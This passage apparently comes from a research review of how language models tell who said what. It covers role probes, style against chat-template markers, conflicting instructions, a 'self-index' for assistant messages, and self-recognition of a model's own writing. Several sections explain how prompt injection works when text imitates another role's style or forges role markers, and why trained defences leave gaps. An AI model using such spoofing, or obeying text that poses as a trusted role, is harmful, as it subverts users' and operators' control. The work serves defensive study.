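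The reasoning probe can score text as gpt-oss-20b's reasoning even when another model wrote it. Ye and colleagues placed another model's passages, written in a similar style, inside user messages. These averaged 79 percent on the probe, higher than gpt-oss-20b's genuine reasoning in the same experiment (68 percent). The reasoning discussed above was sampled from gpt-oss-20b itself, so it left open the possibility that the probe was responding to something more specific than style.

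The percentages measure how far the activations lie in a certain direction, not the model's own confidence. Even when a percentage is high, information about the true role could still be present elsewhere in the activations.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with 200 conversations and four open-weight models. User-written text averaged between 84 and 100 percent on the user probe when it had the correct markers. When the whole conversation was inside tool markers, the user text still averaged between 76 and 88 percent, and the tool probe never exceeded 20 percent. Style outweighed the markers from the early layers on.

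This larger test covered users' messages and models' replies, so the result for reasoning depends more on gpt-oss-20b. That model may be unusual. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay about the work, notes that fewer models separate reasoning from other text so clearly.

Tokens also registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the context, and inserting system markers did not change this. Wang and colleagues had found the same positional shortcut in their models' outputs.

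### Does the probe measure a cause?

Text that poses as another role can gain that role's authority. Ye and colleagues argue that this happens because the model mistakes the text's role. When they had the imitation reasoning reworded in plainer language, its average score on the reasoning probe fell from 79 to 29 percent. Across the models they tested, the rate at which the model went along with the text fell from 61 to 10 percent.

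Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, repeated the main experiments on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. But Mogford objected to the causal claim, because style might separately affect the model's behaviour and the probe's reading. Two of Mogford's findings suggest this. About 95 percent of the difference in activations between the original and rewritten passages lay outside the directions the probe reads, and among passages written in the same style, the probe no longer predicted the model's behaviour.

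Mogford tested Ye and colleagues' claim directly by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Pushing the activations along the probe's reasoning direction changed the probe's reading but had little effect on behaviour. A direction chosen specifically to change behaviour hardly worked either, so the method was too weak to confirm or refute the claim. Replacing all the activations for a passage did change behaviour, but a random change of the same size had just as much effect. These tests used one model and 16 prompts.

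Charles Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's direction measures the model's internal sense of role but doesn't drive it. Ye also conceded that rewriting a passage "changes a lot of stuff simultaneously", which makes other explanations hard to rule out. Ye relied more on another experiment for the causal claim, one that varied only the text around a request. The agent carried out the request 2 percent of the time when the request registered as least user-like and 70 percent when it registered as most user-like.

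The reading came before the model's action, so the action cannot have caused it. Ye argues that a hidden common cause is also implausible, because it would have to change with both the genuine markers and the role that the surrounding text suggests, and affect whether the model complies. In Ye's view, anything that did all this would be the model's sense of the role or a part of it.

This is a better argument than the one from rewriting, but it depends on the assumption that the surrounding text affects compliance only by changing the apparent role. If some versions also made the request seem more routine or less suspicious, that could raise compliance even if the apparent role stayed the same.

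The dispute is about why models act on misplaced text. It doesn't affect the earlier finding, since Mogford agrees that the probes measure something real and that style changes their readings.

### Asking models who said what

Edelman and colleagues used a more direct test that requires no access to activations. They gave a model a conversation, picked a few words that occurred only once in it, and asked whether the message containing those words was a tool result. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to "Yes" and "No".

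The test had two conditions, misleading content and imitated structure. For misleading content, the researchers combined the text of several consecutive messages from a real conversation between a user and an agent into one message, so a user's sentence might appear in the middle of a tool result. Because nothing in the text imitated a marker, only the wording could mislead the model. For imitated structure, they filled all the messages with random web text, so that the wording gave no clue to the sender, and added text that looked like markers. They tried several kinds of imitation and reported the one that worked best on each model.

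Models differed in whether misleading content or imitated structure caused more mistakes. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely made mistakes because of misleading content but often failed when the structure was imitated. It seems to rely mostly on structure, but not only on the genuine markers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that style always outweighs markers, which Ye and colleagues' results might suggest.

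A model's answer to a question about its context may not reflect how it treats the text when it acts. Edelman and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment by asking two open-weight models whether the user had sent a particular passage. The models misattributed part of a tool result to the user if and only if that part had misled them into acting on it.

The exact mixture of cues that models use is less certain. Edelman and colleagues report that the results change with the wording of the question, and they don't claim that any model uses the same mixture everywhere. The models they tested that did well in one condition tended to do badly in the other, but they caution that this pattern is probably weaker than it looks.

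### A small model that learns to track roles

To see how such mixtures might arise, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations. Each message came from a user, a tool or the assistant, and consisted of words drawn at random. User and tool messages shared a vocabulary but used its words with different frequencies. The assistant's word frequencies depended on whether it was replying to a user or a tool, so the model had to identify the sender of the previous message to predict the assistant's words well.

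The training imitated the stages that real models go through:

1. In pretraining (500 steps), 90 percent of the conversations had no markers at all, much like ordinary prose. The other 10 percent had markers made of ordinary tokens, like a written dialogue. In most of this text, the model could identify the speaker only from the words.
2. In instruction tuning (200 steps), every message had genuine special tokens and the correct role word, and the wording always fitted the role.
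3. In adversarial training (400 steps), half of the conversations contained user messages with a tool's typical words or tool messages with a user's. The assistant's replies still followed the true role, so relying on the wording now led to wrong predictions.

The researchers looked at the model's attention after the second and third stages. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it processes a new one, and the attention weights show how much it draws from each.

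After instruction tuning, the model put almost all its attention on nearby content words, although every message had a genuine role marker. It was nearly perfect on ordinary conversations. It made errors when the wording was misleading, but not when only the markers were imitated. This matches the first row of the table of rules.

After adversarial training, the model attended to the most recent role word at the start of what looked like a message. It resisted misleading wording, but it treated imitated markers like genuine ones and failed the test it had passed before. Combining misleading wording with imitated markers still worked almost as well as before. Training had moved the model from the first row of the table to the second.

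None of the training after pretraining included imitated markers, so the model never had the chance to learn to tell them from genuine ones. Pretraining may even have encouraged it to use the imitations, because markers made of ordinary tokens were correct during pretraining. The attention patterns were averages over 64 training runs, and a three-layer model gave similar results.

Real models learn from far more varied text, so the researchers ran a similar test on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They trained one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitated markers, then asked both who had sent particular passages. The table shows how often each copy answered correctly on examples neither had seen in training.

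| Test | Before training | Trained on misleading content | Trained on imitated markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Imitations of other markers | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each copy learned to handle the problem it was trained on, but improved little on the other problem. If either copy had learned to rely only on genuine markers, it would have passed every test. The result also supports the explanation based on the small model, because imitated markers again remained effective after training against misleading content.

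### Which of two conflicting instructions wins?

Other researchers have studied the same cues by giving models conflicting instructions. An agent might receive one instruction to name data fields in one style and another to use a different style. If the model chooses between them by role markers, moving an instruction to another role should change which one it follows. But a system message usually also comes first and reads like a policy, so role, position and wording tend to change together.

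Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these cues by keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and varying its position, its role and whether a line of text named its source. They tested 14 open-weight models, most of them both with and without reasoning, and collected almost 1.9 million replies.

Whether two conflicting instructions were in the same message or separate ones had a large effect on which one models followed, even when neither message outranked the other. When both were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When they were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 percent.

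The effect of the system role depended on the model. When a later message contradicted an operator's instruction in the system message, Qwen 3 models followed the operator in 6 to 17 percent of replies, and Qwen 3.5 models in 12 to 42 percent. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank the developer above the user, followed the operator in 63 and 76 percent.

Laddha and colleagues then compared an instruction in a real system message with the same instruction in a user message, placed under a line of text calling it the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the instruction less often when it was in the system message, by between 6 and 49 percentage points. This drop is weaker evidence against the role markers than it appears, because the instruction's position may have caused it. The chat templates also put the tool definitions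 in the system message, so moving the instruction changed where it stood in relation to them. In formatting tasks, which had no such tools, no model showed this drop, and the gpt-oss models followed the instruction 11 to 14 points more often when it was in the system message.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, also found that the direction of the system role's effect differs between models. They used 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. For each pair, they measured how often a model followed a requirement when it was in the system message and how often it followed the same requirement when both requirements were in the user's message. The system role raised this share by 45 points for Gemma-4-31B and 20 points for gpt-oss-20b, but lowered it by 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B. It made almost no difference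 for Gemma-3-27B, whose template has no separate system role and puts the system message's text into the user's turn.

The stated authority of a source can also affect what a model does, though perhaps not much. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 450 tasks and changed only how authoritative the source of a piece of information was said to be. The agents chose a different action in 5.4 percent of cases where the information competed with the correct decision and in 1.7 percent of cases where it supported that decision.

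A model that follows the wrong instruction might still represent both senders correctly and simply favour the later instruction, just as a person can ignore a request she knows came from her manager. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B followed the system in only 10 percent of conflicts, yet a probe predicted from its activations which side would win with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the requirements and each side's phrasing reached 80 percent. But the probe was predicting the outcome of the conflict rather than the sender of each instruction, so its accuracy does not show whether the model had the roles right. The "who said what" test is better evidence about attribution than studies of conflicting instructions, which show which cues affect a model's choices.

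### Labels and inference in people and models

People also use content to decide who said something. The dinner guest, for example, attributed remarks about medicine to the doctor because she had forgotten who made them. Even if people store labels for sources, they can lose those labels.

A model may likewise infer the source of a text from how it reads, even when the correct label is still in its context. Ye and colleagues compare this with judging a stranger's profession from how they talk and dress instead of checking their ID. Clothes are a reasonable guide when there is no ID to check, but a poor one when an ID is available and the person may have dressed to mislead.

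In the source monitoring framework, people combine several cues with different weights. Edelman and colleagues' small network does too, but the best weights for a model are different. People benefit from using several cues because none is always right. When a model has to identify which role sent a message, the genuine role marker is always right, so giving any weight to style can only introduce errors.

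A role marker identifies the sender of a message but not the author of every sentence in it. A user may paste in a letter from a landlord, or a tool may return a web page that quotes ten people. The model has to use style and meaning to work out who wrote each part, as a human reader would, without letting them change the message's role.

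## Do language models represent their own messages as their own?

Li and colleagues tested whether language models represent text in the assistant role differently from the same text in other roles. They prepared 150 short, neutral descriptions, such as one of a ledger page with three entries. None contained "I", "you", a role name or an instruction. They put each description into an assistant message, a user message and a system message, using each model's own chat template, and ran all three versions through 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. The wording was identical, so the role could not be inferred from style or meaning.

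In the main experiment, the message opened the conversation, and then came a user message with a question or a neutral request. The researchers did all fitting on half of the texts and tested on the other half.

### How far apart are the three versions?

At each layer, the researchers averaged a model's activations over the tokens of the message and measured the distance between each pair of versions. D_US is the distance between the user and system versions, D_AU between the assistant and user versions, and D_AS between the assistant and system versions. They then calculated a ratio:

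R_A = D_US ÷ ½(D_AU + D_AS)

R_A is the distance between the two outside versions divided by the average distance from the assistant version to each of them. If all three versions are equally far apart, R_A is 1. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, R_A was already 0.26 after the first layer, so the assistant version was on average nearly four times as far from the other two as they were from each other.

The researchers calculated the same ratio for the user and system roles. They say a layer carries a "self-index" if R_A is the smallest of the three ratios in at least 80 percent of the held-out texts. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third carries it, either on the message itself or at the point where the model begins its answer. Thirteen of the 25 models had one, including Qwen3.8-27B, in which all 64 layers carried it.

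R_A is the smallest ratio exactly when the user and system versions are the closest pair. The criterion therefore measures the consistency of the order more than the size of the differences. For example, distances of 9, 10 and 10 would pass if the order were the same in most texts. Some pair must be the closest, so a model could also pass because its user and system messages happen to be alike. The count of 13 is only modest evidence that models treat their own role specially.

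Better evidence comes from the models' predictions of each next token in the message. In the models that could also report who wrote it, predictions differed a median of 5.1 times as much between the assistant version and the outside versions as they did among the outside versions. The median ratio was 1.3 in models that had only the self-index and 0.46 in models without one.

Li and colleagues also worked out how large this effect should be. For small differences in the last layer, the divergence between two predictions grows with the square of the distance between the activations, so the ratio of divergences should be about 1/R_A². The order of the 25 models nearly matched this prediction (a rank correlation of 0.94). Some agreement is unsurprising, because a model computes its predictions from its last layer, but the result does show that the output varies with the self-index.

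To compare the effect with that of ordinary words, the researchers kept a text in a user message and changed one word in the sentence before it, such as "hospital" to "school". In models that could identify who wrote the message, this changed the predictions a median of 8 percent as much as moving the text from the user role to the assistant role did. In models without a self-index, the figure was 81 percent.

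### Asking who wrote the message

The researchers then asked each model who had written the message, with the options "You (the AI assistant)", "The user" and "The system". They counted a model as recognizing its own messages if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user messages or system messages. Seven models did, and all seven had a self-index. If recognition and the self-index were unrelated, the chance that all seven would have one would be C(13,7) ÷ C(25,7), or about 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, although the seven include two Qwen models and two gpt-oss models.

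The standard for recognition is lenient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97 percent of assistant messages, but LG's EXAONE-4.0.1-32B did so for only 17 percent, compared with at most 5 percent of messages from the other roles. When the seven models got the source wrong, they mostly attributed assistant messages to someone else (the externalizing error) and rarely claimed user or system messages as their own.

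Moonlight-16B-A3B had no self-index by the 80 percent criterion, but it gave "you" 7 percentage points more probability for assistant messages, so a slightly more lenient criterion would have made it an exception.

Six models had a self-index but did not recognize their own messages. GLM-4.6V-Flash had one at every layer, but when it answered without reasoning, it gave "you" a probability of 0.55 for assistant messages and 0.54 for other messages. A model can evidently represent its role without using that representation to identify its own messages.

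Conversations rarely open with an assistant message, so the researchers repeated the test on 17 models with a user's request before the message. Again, every model that recognized its own messages had a self-index. Google's Gemma-4-31B, which had no self-index and did not recognize its messages in the main experiment, now had a self-index and recognized them. Whether a model has a self-index can therefore depend on how the conversation is arranged.

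### Separating attribution from guessing

The threshold model used for human source memory gives a rough idea of how much of a model's score could be guessing. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Suppose it detects every message, since the message is in its context, and identifies the source with the same probability *d* in every role. If it otherwise guesses "you" with probability *a*, then:

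*d* + (1 − *d*)*a* = 0.77 for its own messages

(1 − *d*)*a* = 0.07 for other messages

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *d* = 0.70, so *a* = 0.07 ÷ 0.30, or about 0.23. On these assumptions, the model identifies the source 70 percent of the time and guesses "you" in about 23 percent of the remaining cases. Li and colleagues do not report this result, which is given here only as an illustration.

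The same calculation for GLM-4.6V-Flash gives a *d* of 0.01 and a guessing rate of about 0.55. Its high rate of answering "you" for its own messages comes almost entirely from a tendency to give that answer regardless of who wrote the message.

The estimate for Qwen3.8-27B depends on the assumption that it identifies all sources equally well. It would produce the same 0.77 and 0.07 if it identified 54 percent of its own messages and 86 percent of the others, and guessed "you" half the time. Its answers alone don't show whether it is reluctant to say "you" or is worse at identifying its own messages. The question also had three possible answers, which the calculation reduces to "you" and "not you". Bell and colleagues' study of advertisements used a three-source version of the threshold model, which needs more parameters.

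An all-or-nothing model may not suit these data. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a higher probability for the assistant version of each of the 150 texts, which looks more like a graded signal than one that is present for 70 percent of messages and absent for the rest. In signal detection theory, the same two rates give a *d*′ of about 2.2.

### Removing and installing the self-index

To find out whether models use the self-index, Li and colleagues changed it and watched the answers. At each layer, they identified the eight directions along which the assistant version of a text differed most from the user version. They then replaced a message's values along those directions with the values the same text had in the other role:

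new *x* = *x* + (*yB* − *xB*)*B*ᵀ

Here *x* is the activations being edited, *y* is the activations for the same text in the other role, and *B* contains the eight directions. The term in brackets is the difference between the two versions along those directions, and *B*ᵀ converts it back into a change in the activations, leaving everything else as it was.

"Removal" gives an assistant message the values from its user version, and "installation" gives a user message the values from its assistant version. The table shows how often six models answered "you" before any edit, and how much of the gap between the two roles each edit closed. A figure above 100 percent means the edit overshot the other role's rate.

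| Model | "You" for assistant message | "You" for user message | Gap closed by removal | Gap closed by installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | 97% | 0% | 99% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 0% | 99% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% |
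| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% |

Removing the eight directions worked in every model, but installing them had much less effect in GLM-5.3-Flash, raising the rate of "you" by only about 3 points. In that model, labeling a message as its own seems to require something beyond these directions.

An edit might change answers just by disturbing the model, so the researchers also replaced the values along eight random directions. This had almost no effect in the Qwen and gpt-oss models, but it closed 36 percent of the gap in MiMo, so the evidence that the fitted directions are special is weaker for that model.

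The researchers also asked for the last number in the message and for the product of two unrelated numbers. Every model answered at least 93 percent of these questions correctly, with or without the edits. The edits had therefore not made the message unreadable or damaged the models' calculations in general. In the Qwen and gpt-oss models, swapping the values of user and system messages raised the rate of "you" answers by at most 10 points, so an arbitrary change of role was not enough to produce a claim.

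### A game that depends on who spoke

The self-index might matter only when someone asks about authorship. To check this, Li and colleagues had models play a number-guessing game in which nobody asked them who had written anything. The system message explained that one player, the setter, chooses a secret number and the other guesses it. A later message said that its writer would be the setter. If that message was in the assistant role, the model was the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it was in the user role, the model should guess a number.

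The researchers first ran eight trial games without edits and kept only models that acted correctly and could answer a factual question about the game. MiMo and EXAONE failed because they usually acted as the setter regardless of who had made the announcement. The other models acted as the setter in every trial game when the announcement was in the assistant role and in none when it was in the user role. The table shows how the edits changed the share of games in which these models acted as the setter, under one of the two system messages the researchers tried.

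| Model | Removal | Installation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 0 points | +25 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | −4 points | 0 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | −36 points | +72 points |
| gpt-oss-120b | −100 points | +20 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 points | +66 points |

Li and colleagues stress that no edit moved a model's role against their prediction, but the shares started at 100 and 0 percent, so they could hardly have moved the other way. The comparison with random directions is more informative, because edits along those directions changed the share by at most 2 points.

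The game shows that models use the self-index for more than answering a question about authorship, but also that they have other ways of working out their role. Removing the self-index stopped Qwen3.8-27B from claiming its own messages with reasoning off, but the model still acted as the setter in every game. The edits never touched the message's header, so the model could have got its role from there.

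### How much depends on the template?

Some chat templates add more than the role word to an assistant message. Qwen3.8-27B's template, for example, puts an empty reasoning block before the text. In the mode without reasoning, omitting this block cut the probability of "you" from 0.79 to 0.10, even though the message still had a genuine "assistant" marker. The self-index remained in only 9 of the 64 layers, all early. With reasoning, the model did better and still answered "you" for 63 percent of its messages.

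The gpt-oss models depended less on such additions. Hiding the two tokens the template adds lowered the rate of "you" from 77 to 61 percent in gpt-oss-20b and from 97 to 94 percent in gpt-oss-120b.

Li and colleagues reply that installation makes models attribute user messages to themselves, even though those messages contain no added formatting. This is good evidence that the models use an internal difference, but it does not show that the role word produces that difference, because the installed values came from a version of the message with that formatting.

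They also point out that phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index although their templates insert nothing before the text of an assistant message. But neither model could say who wrote a message. In all seven models that could, the template inserts something before the text. At least seven of the twelve models without a self-index have templates that insert nothing.

The older Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B share Qwen3.8-27B's architecture but have no self-index. Li and colleagues conjecture that a model develops one in training that rewards it for distinguishing its own records from everything else, such as reinforcement learning on agent tasks. But the older models' templates also lack the empty reasoning block, so the comparison cannot show whether training or format explains the difference. Both may contribute, since a model has to learn in training that the block belongs to its own messages.

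### The right role but the wrong author

None of the models had written the texts in this experiment, so "you" was always the wrong answer if "Who wrote the message?" means which system produced the words. EXAONE did not identify 83 percent of its assistant messages as its own. It may have failed to use the role marker, or it may have classified a description of a ledger page as something it would not have written.

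Other models do sometimes disown text in the assistant role. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a test in which earlier assistant messages contained seriously harmful actions that the model had not taken. When asked about them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 percent of the conversations. The test did not include harmful actions that the model had taken for comparison, so some of these answers may only reflect the harmful content.

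In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted a word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word an accident. When the researchers also added the internal pattern for the word to the model's earlier activations, the model said the word was intentional. In Claude Opus 4.1, adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect. The word was in the model's reply in every case, so the answer must have depended on whether the word fitted the model's earlier activations.

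The wording of a text and its role can also have separate effects. *From Simulation to Enaction* measured how certain Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's next-token predictions were as it read answers written by itself and by four other models. The predictions were more certain for its own answers, whether these were in the assistant role, in the user role or unmarked. Putting an answer in the assistant role also increased certainty, whichever model had written it. Li and colleagues kept the text the same, so they measured only the effect of the role.

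### Does this amount to a "functional self"?

Li and colleagues define a system as having a functional self if it can distinguish what belongs to its own role from what came from outside. They leave aside whether models have experiences. A model that recognizes its own messages meets this definition, but one could also say that it tells roles apart.

The stronger term is defensible. In the models that recognize their messages, the assistant role differs from the user and system roles far more than those two differ from each other, so the models do more than distinguish three labels. The game shows that they also act on this difference. The term has a precedent in research on the mind. *A Philosophical Perspective on the Relation between Cortical Midline Structures* discusses a "functional self/non-self distinction", which lets an organism separate signals caused by its own actions from other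 signals without having to think about itself.

The comparison with organisms also shows a problem with the term "self-index." Li and colleagues liken the self-index to corollary discharge, the signal that keeps a singing cricket from responding to its own chirps. According to *A primer on corollary discharges*, animals derive such signals from the commands that move their muscles, so they depend on the animal's own actions. A model's self-index comes from the format of a message, so a message that a developer invented gets the same self-index as one the model wrote.

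Li and colleagues compare recognizing a message with an animal recognizing itself in a mirror. *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind* classes mirror recognition as awareness of the self as an object, which always involves identifying something as oneself. That fits the models better, because identification can be mistaken, and installation causes such mistakes.

It is also unclear whose self the term would refer to. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write short summaries in the voices of different characters and then asked it which ones it had written. As the ordinary assistant, it put the average probability that it had written the librarian's summaries at 0.89, and the pirate's at 0.05. When told to be one of the characters, it mostly claimed that character's summaries. Its answers therefore depended on the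 character it was playing, even though the same network had written all the summaries.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) looked for a special representation of the assistant in Qwen3-32B's activations and found none. They trained probes to identify the traits of fictional people whom the user and the assistant took turns describing. The model stored information about people described earlier partly according to whether the current speaker had described them, and did so in the same way for both speakers. The results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves. This is evidence against a general "self" around which models organize a conversation, but it does not contradict the self-index. The probes identified traits rather than the source of a message, and Qwen3-32B was not among the 25 models.

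"Role discrimination" describes everything that Li and colleagues measured, if one adds that some models set their own role apart from the other two. "Functional self" suggests more, partly because some AI researchers use it for a lasting set of values and preferences, which this experiment did not examine. Including tool messages would help to show how special the assistant role is. If tool messages were as far from user messages as assistant messages are, there would be less reason to call the difference a self.

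### Why style can still win

Li and colleagues kept the style neutral and varied only the role, so these results need not conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who used role probes and found that style can outweigh role markers when the two conflict. Both studies included gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant marker moves some internal reading one unit towards "assistant", a user marker moves it one unit towards "user", and a strongly assistant-like style moves it three units towards "assistant". A neutral text then reads +1 in an assistant message and −1 in a user message, so the sign matches the role. An assistant-like text in a user message reads 3 − 1 = +2, which falls on the "assistant" side despite the user marker. A model can therefore have a self-index at every layer and still mistake a good imitation for its own words.

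The two studies agree about neutral text, since Ye and colleagues could not have trained their probes on it unless the markers had affected the activations.

Neither study shows how large the two effects are on a common scale. The self-index is large compared with the effect of changing "hospital" to "school", but a change of style alters many words at once. An experiment could measure both effects in the same model by putting texts in several styles into every role. Removing the self-index from a user message that the model treats as its own would then show whether imitation works through the same eight directions or another mechanism.

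## Can a model recognize its own writing without a role marker?

Suppose someone asks a model for a short story and the next day pastes the story into a new conversation with the question "Did you write this?" The story is in a user message, so its role marker shows only who sent it, and the model has to judge from the text itself. It can consider the style, or how closely the words match its own predictions. It might also use some trace left from producing the text, if one exists.

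Removing the role marker reverses Li and colleagues' test, in which the texts were identical and the marker was the only clue. Recognizing one's own text is called self-recognition, and studies of it without a marker have conflicting results, partly because researchers asked the question in different ways.

### Early findings and a test of ten models

In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that some models could recognize their own summaries. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, reviewing this work in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), write that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from a person's. Also in 2024, Tim Davidson and colleagues asked models to pick out their own answer from several and found that they mostly picked the one they judged best. A model that writes better than its competitors could therefore pass such a test without recognizing its own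 writing.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, then judged the texts from all ten. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right 82.1 percent of the time for the shorter texts and 72.3 percent for the longer ones. Always answering "no" would have scored 90 percent, because other models had written nine-tenths of the texts. When asked to pick the writer from a list of the ten models, they were right about 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

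Most of the models nearly always answered "no" to the first question, though Gemini identified most of the longer texts as its own. In the ten-way task, 94 percent of the answers for short texts and 97.7 percent for long ones named a GPT or Claude model, although those models wrote only 40 percent of the texts. The models' written reasoning often linked good writing with a few well-known developers. GPT-5's reasoning also included the rule that it should not claim a text without being certain.

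A model can score below 90 percent and still recognize its own writing to some extent. Suppose one in ten texts is its own, and it claims 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the others. Its accuracy is only 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 80 = 78 percent, even though it claims its own texts three times as often. A fairer measure is F1, which combines the share of its own texts that a model claims with the share of its claims that are correct. The model in this example would have an F1 of 35 percent, and one that claimed every text would get 18 percent. None of the ten real models reached 30 percent, so they recognized their own writing poorly, if at all.

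### Good writing or one's own writing?

To find out why the studies disagreed, St. Amand and colleagues varied the test. They used up to 21 models and 250 prompts, which asked for summaries, computer code, conversation and answers to safety questions. A model either judged a single text or chose between its own text and another model's. The scoring gave equal weight to a model's own texts and other texts, so a model that always said "no" would score 50 percent.

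Models generally did better when they had two texts to compare. They were nearly always right when the other text came from a model that people rated much lower in a public ranking, but they often did worse than chance when it came from a much stronger model, because they claimed the better text as their own. The researchers also asked the models which text was better, without mentioning authorship. How often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in how often it recognized that text as its own, depending on the type of text.

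Quality explains only part of the models' success. The researchers estimated how accurately each model would tell its own writing from that of an equally rated writer. With two texts, the estimate was above 50 percent in 21 of 23 cases (some models count twice, with and without reasoning), and 17 of these estimates were statistically reliable. With a single text, it was above 50 percent in 19 cases, all statistically reliable. Some of this accuracy may come from cues such as length, which the study did not control for.

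### Newer models can often name the lab

The near-random results of 2025 are out of date for the related question of which company's model wrote a text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs, without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right lab for about 98 percent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They explained their answers by pointing to habits of style, such as hedged claims in GPT texts, spaces around dashes in Claude texts and stock clichés in Gemini texts.

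They did much worse on texts from the other eight labs, where even Fable 5.2 was right only 35 percent of the time. All three attributed at least 89 percent of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues point out that this fits Anthropic's reports that Moonshot had trained models on Claude's output.

The exact model was also hard to identify. Fable 5.2 named it for 64 percent of texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. A Claude model can therefore tell that some Claude model wrote a story without being able to tell whether it wrote the story itself. It recognizes the style much as a critic recognizes a novelist's, and it must also identify itself as a Claude model to count itself among the possible authors. Most models can identify their own family. When Bai and colleagues asked ten models who they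 were, nine always named the right family, but GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time.

The benchmark *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) gave models more help. A model continued a short passage that a person had also continued. It then saw both continuations, labelled "entity 1" and "entity 2", and had to say which entity it was. In another version, it saw a new pair of texts and had to match them to the two entities. Guessing would get half of the 1,200 questions right.

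Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one of 18 models to score above 50 percent on all 15 of the benchmark's abilities, including self-recognition. Three people tried the self-recognition task and answered everything correctly, but three is too few for a firm comparison. The newest models in the benchmark date from August 2025, so its results are weak evidence about current ones. A model could also pass the version with a new pair by matching the styles, without knowing that either was its own.

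### How predictable is the text?

A model could also check how well a text fits its own predictions. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, where *p*ₜ is the probability the model gave to token number *t* after reading everything before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The text's perplexity is 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. If the tokens of another text have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.1, its perplexity is 6.3. The first text is more likely to be the model's own, because sampling usually picks tokens the model gives a high probability.

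A model could in principle use this cue without any extra tool. It predicts the next token at every position as it reads, and the actual token shows whether the prediction was good. But it may not keep track of how good its predictions were, or use that record to answer a question about authorship.

A related measure is how certain a model's predictions are before the next token arrives. *From Simulation to Enaction* found that this certainty is higher when the text is the model's own writing. The difference remained when every model wrote and read as a pirate or a scientist. Within one model, predictions were most certain when it both wrote and read the text as the ordinary assistant. The researchers suggest that familiarity from training and the likelihood of the text both contribute to this.

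### Reading authorship from activations

Perplexity is a much less reliable signal when the original request is missing. A summary that begins "The council has approved the bridge" is easy to predict after reading the news article, but not without it. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) measured how much this matters and tested whether a model's activations provide a better signal.

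They had four small models summarize 8,192 BBC news articles in one or two sentences, and compared these summaries with the BBC's own. For each summary, they averaged the activations in one of the model's middle layers, and they trained a linear classifier on these averages to tell the model's summaries from the BBC's. The table shows how often a method would rank a random summary by the model as more likely to be the model's than a random one by the BBC. Guessing would give 50 percent.

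| Model | Activations, with request | Perplexity, with request | Activations, summary only | Perplexity, summary only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 32.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.8% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 52.3% |

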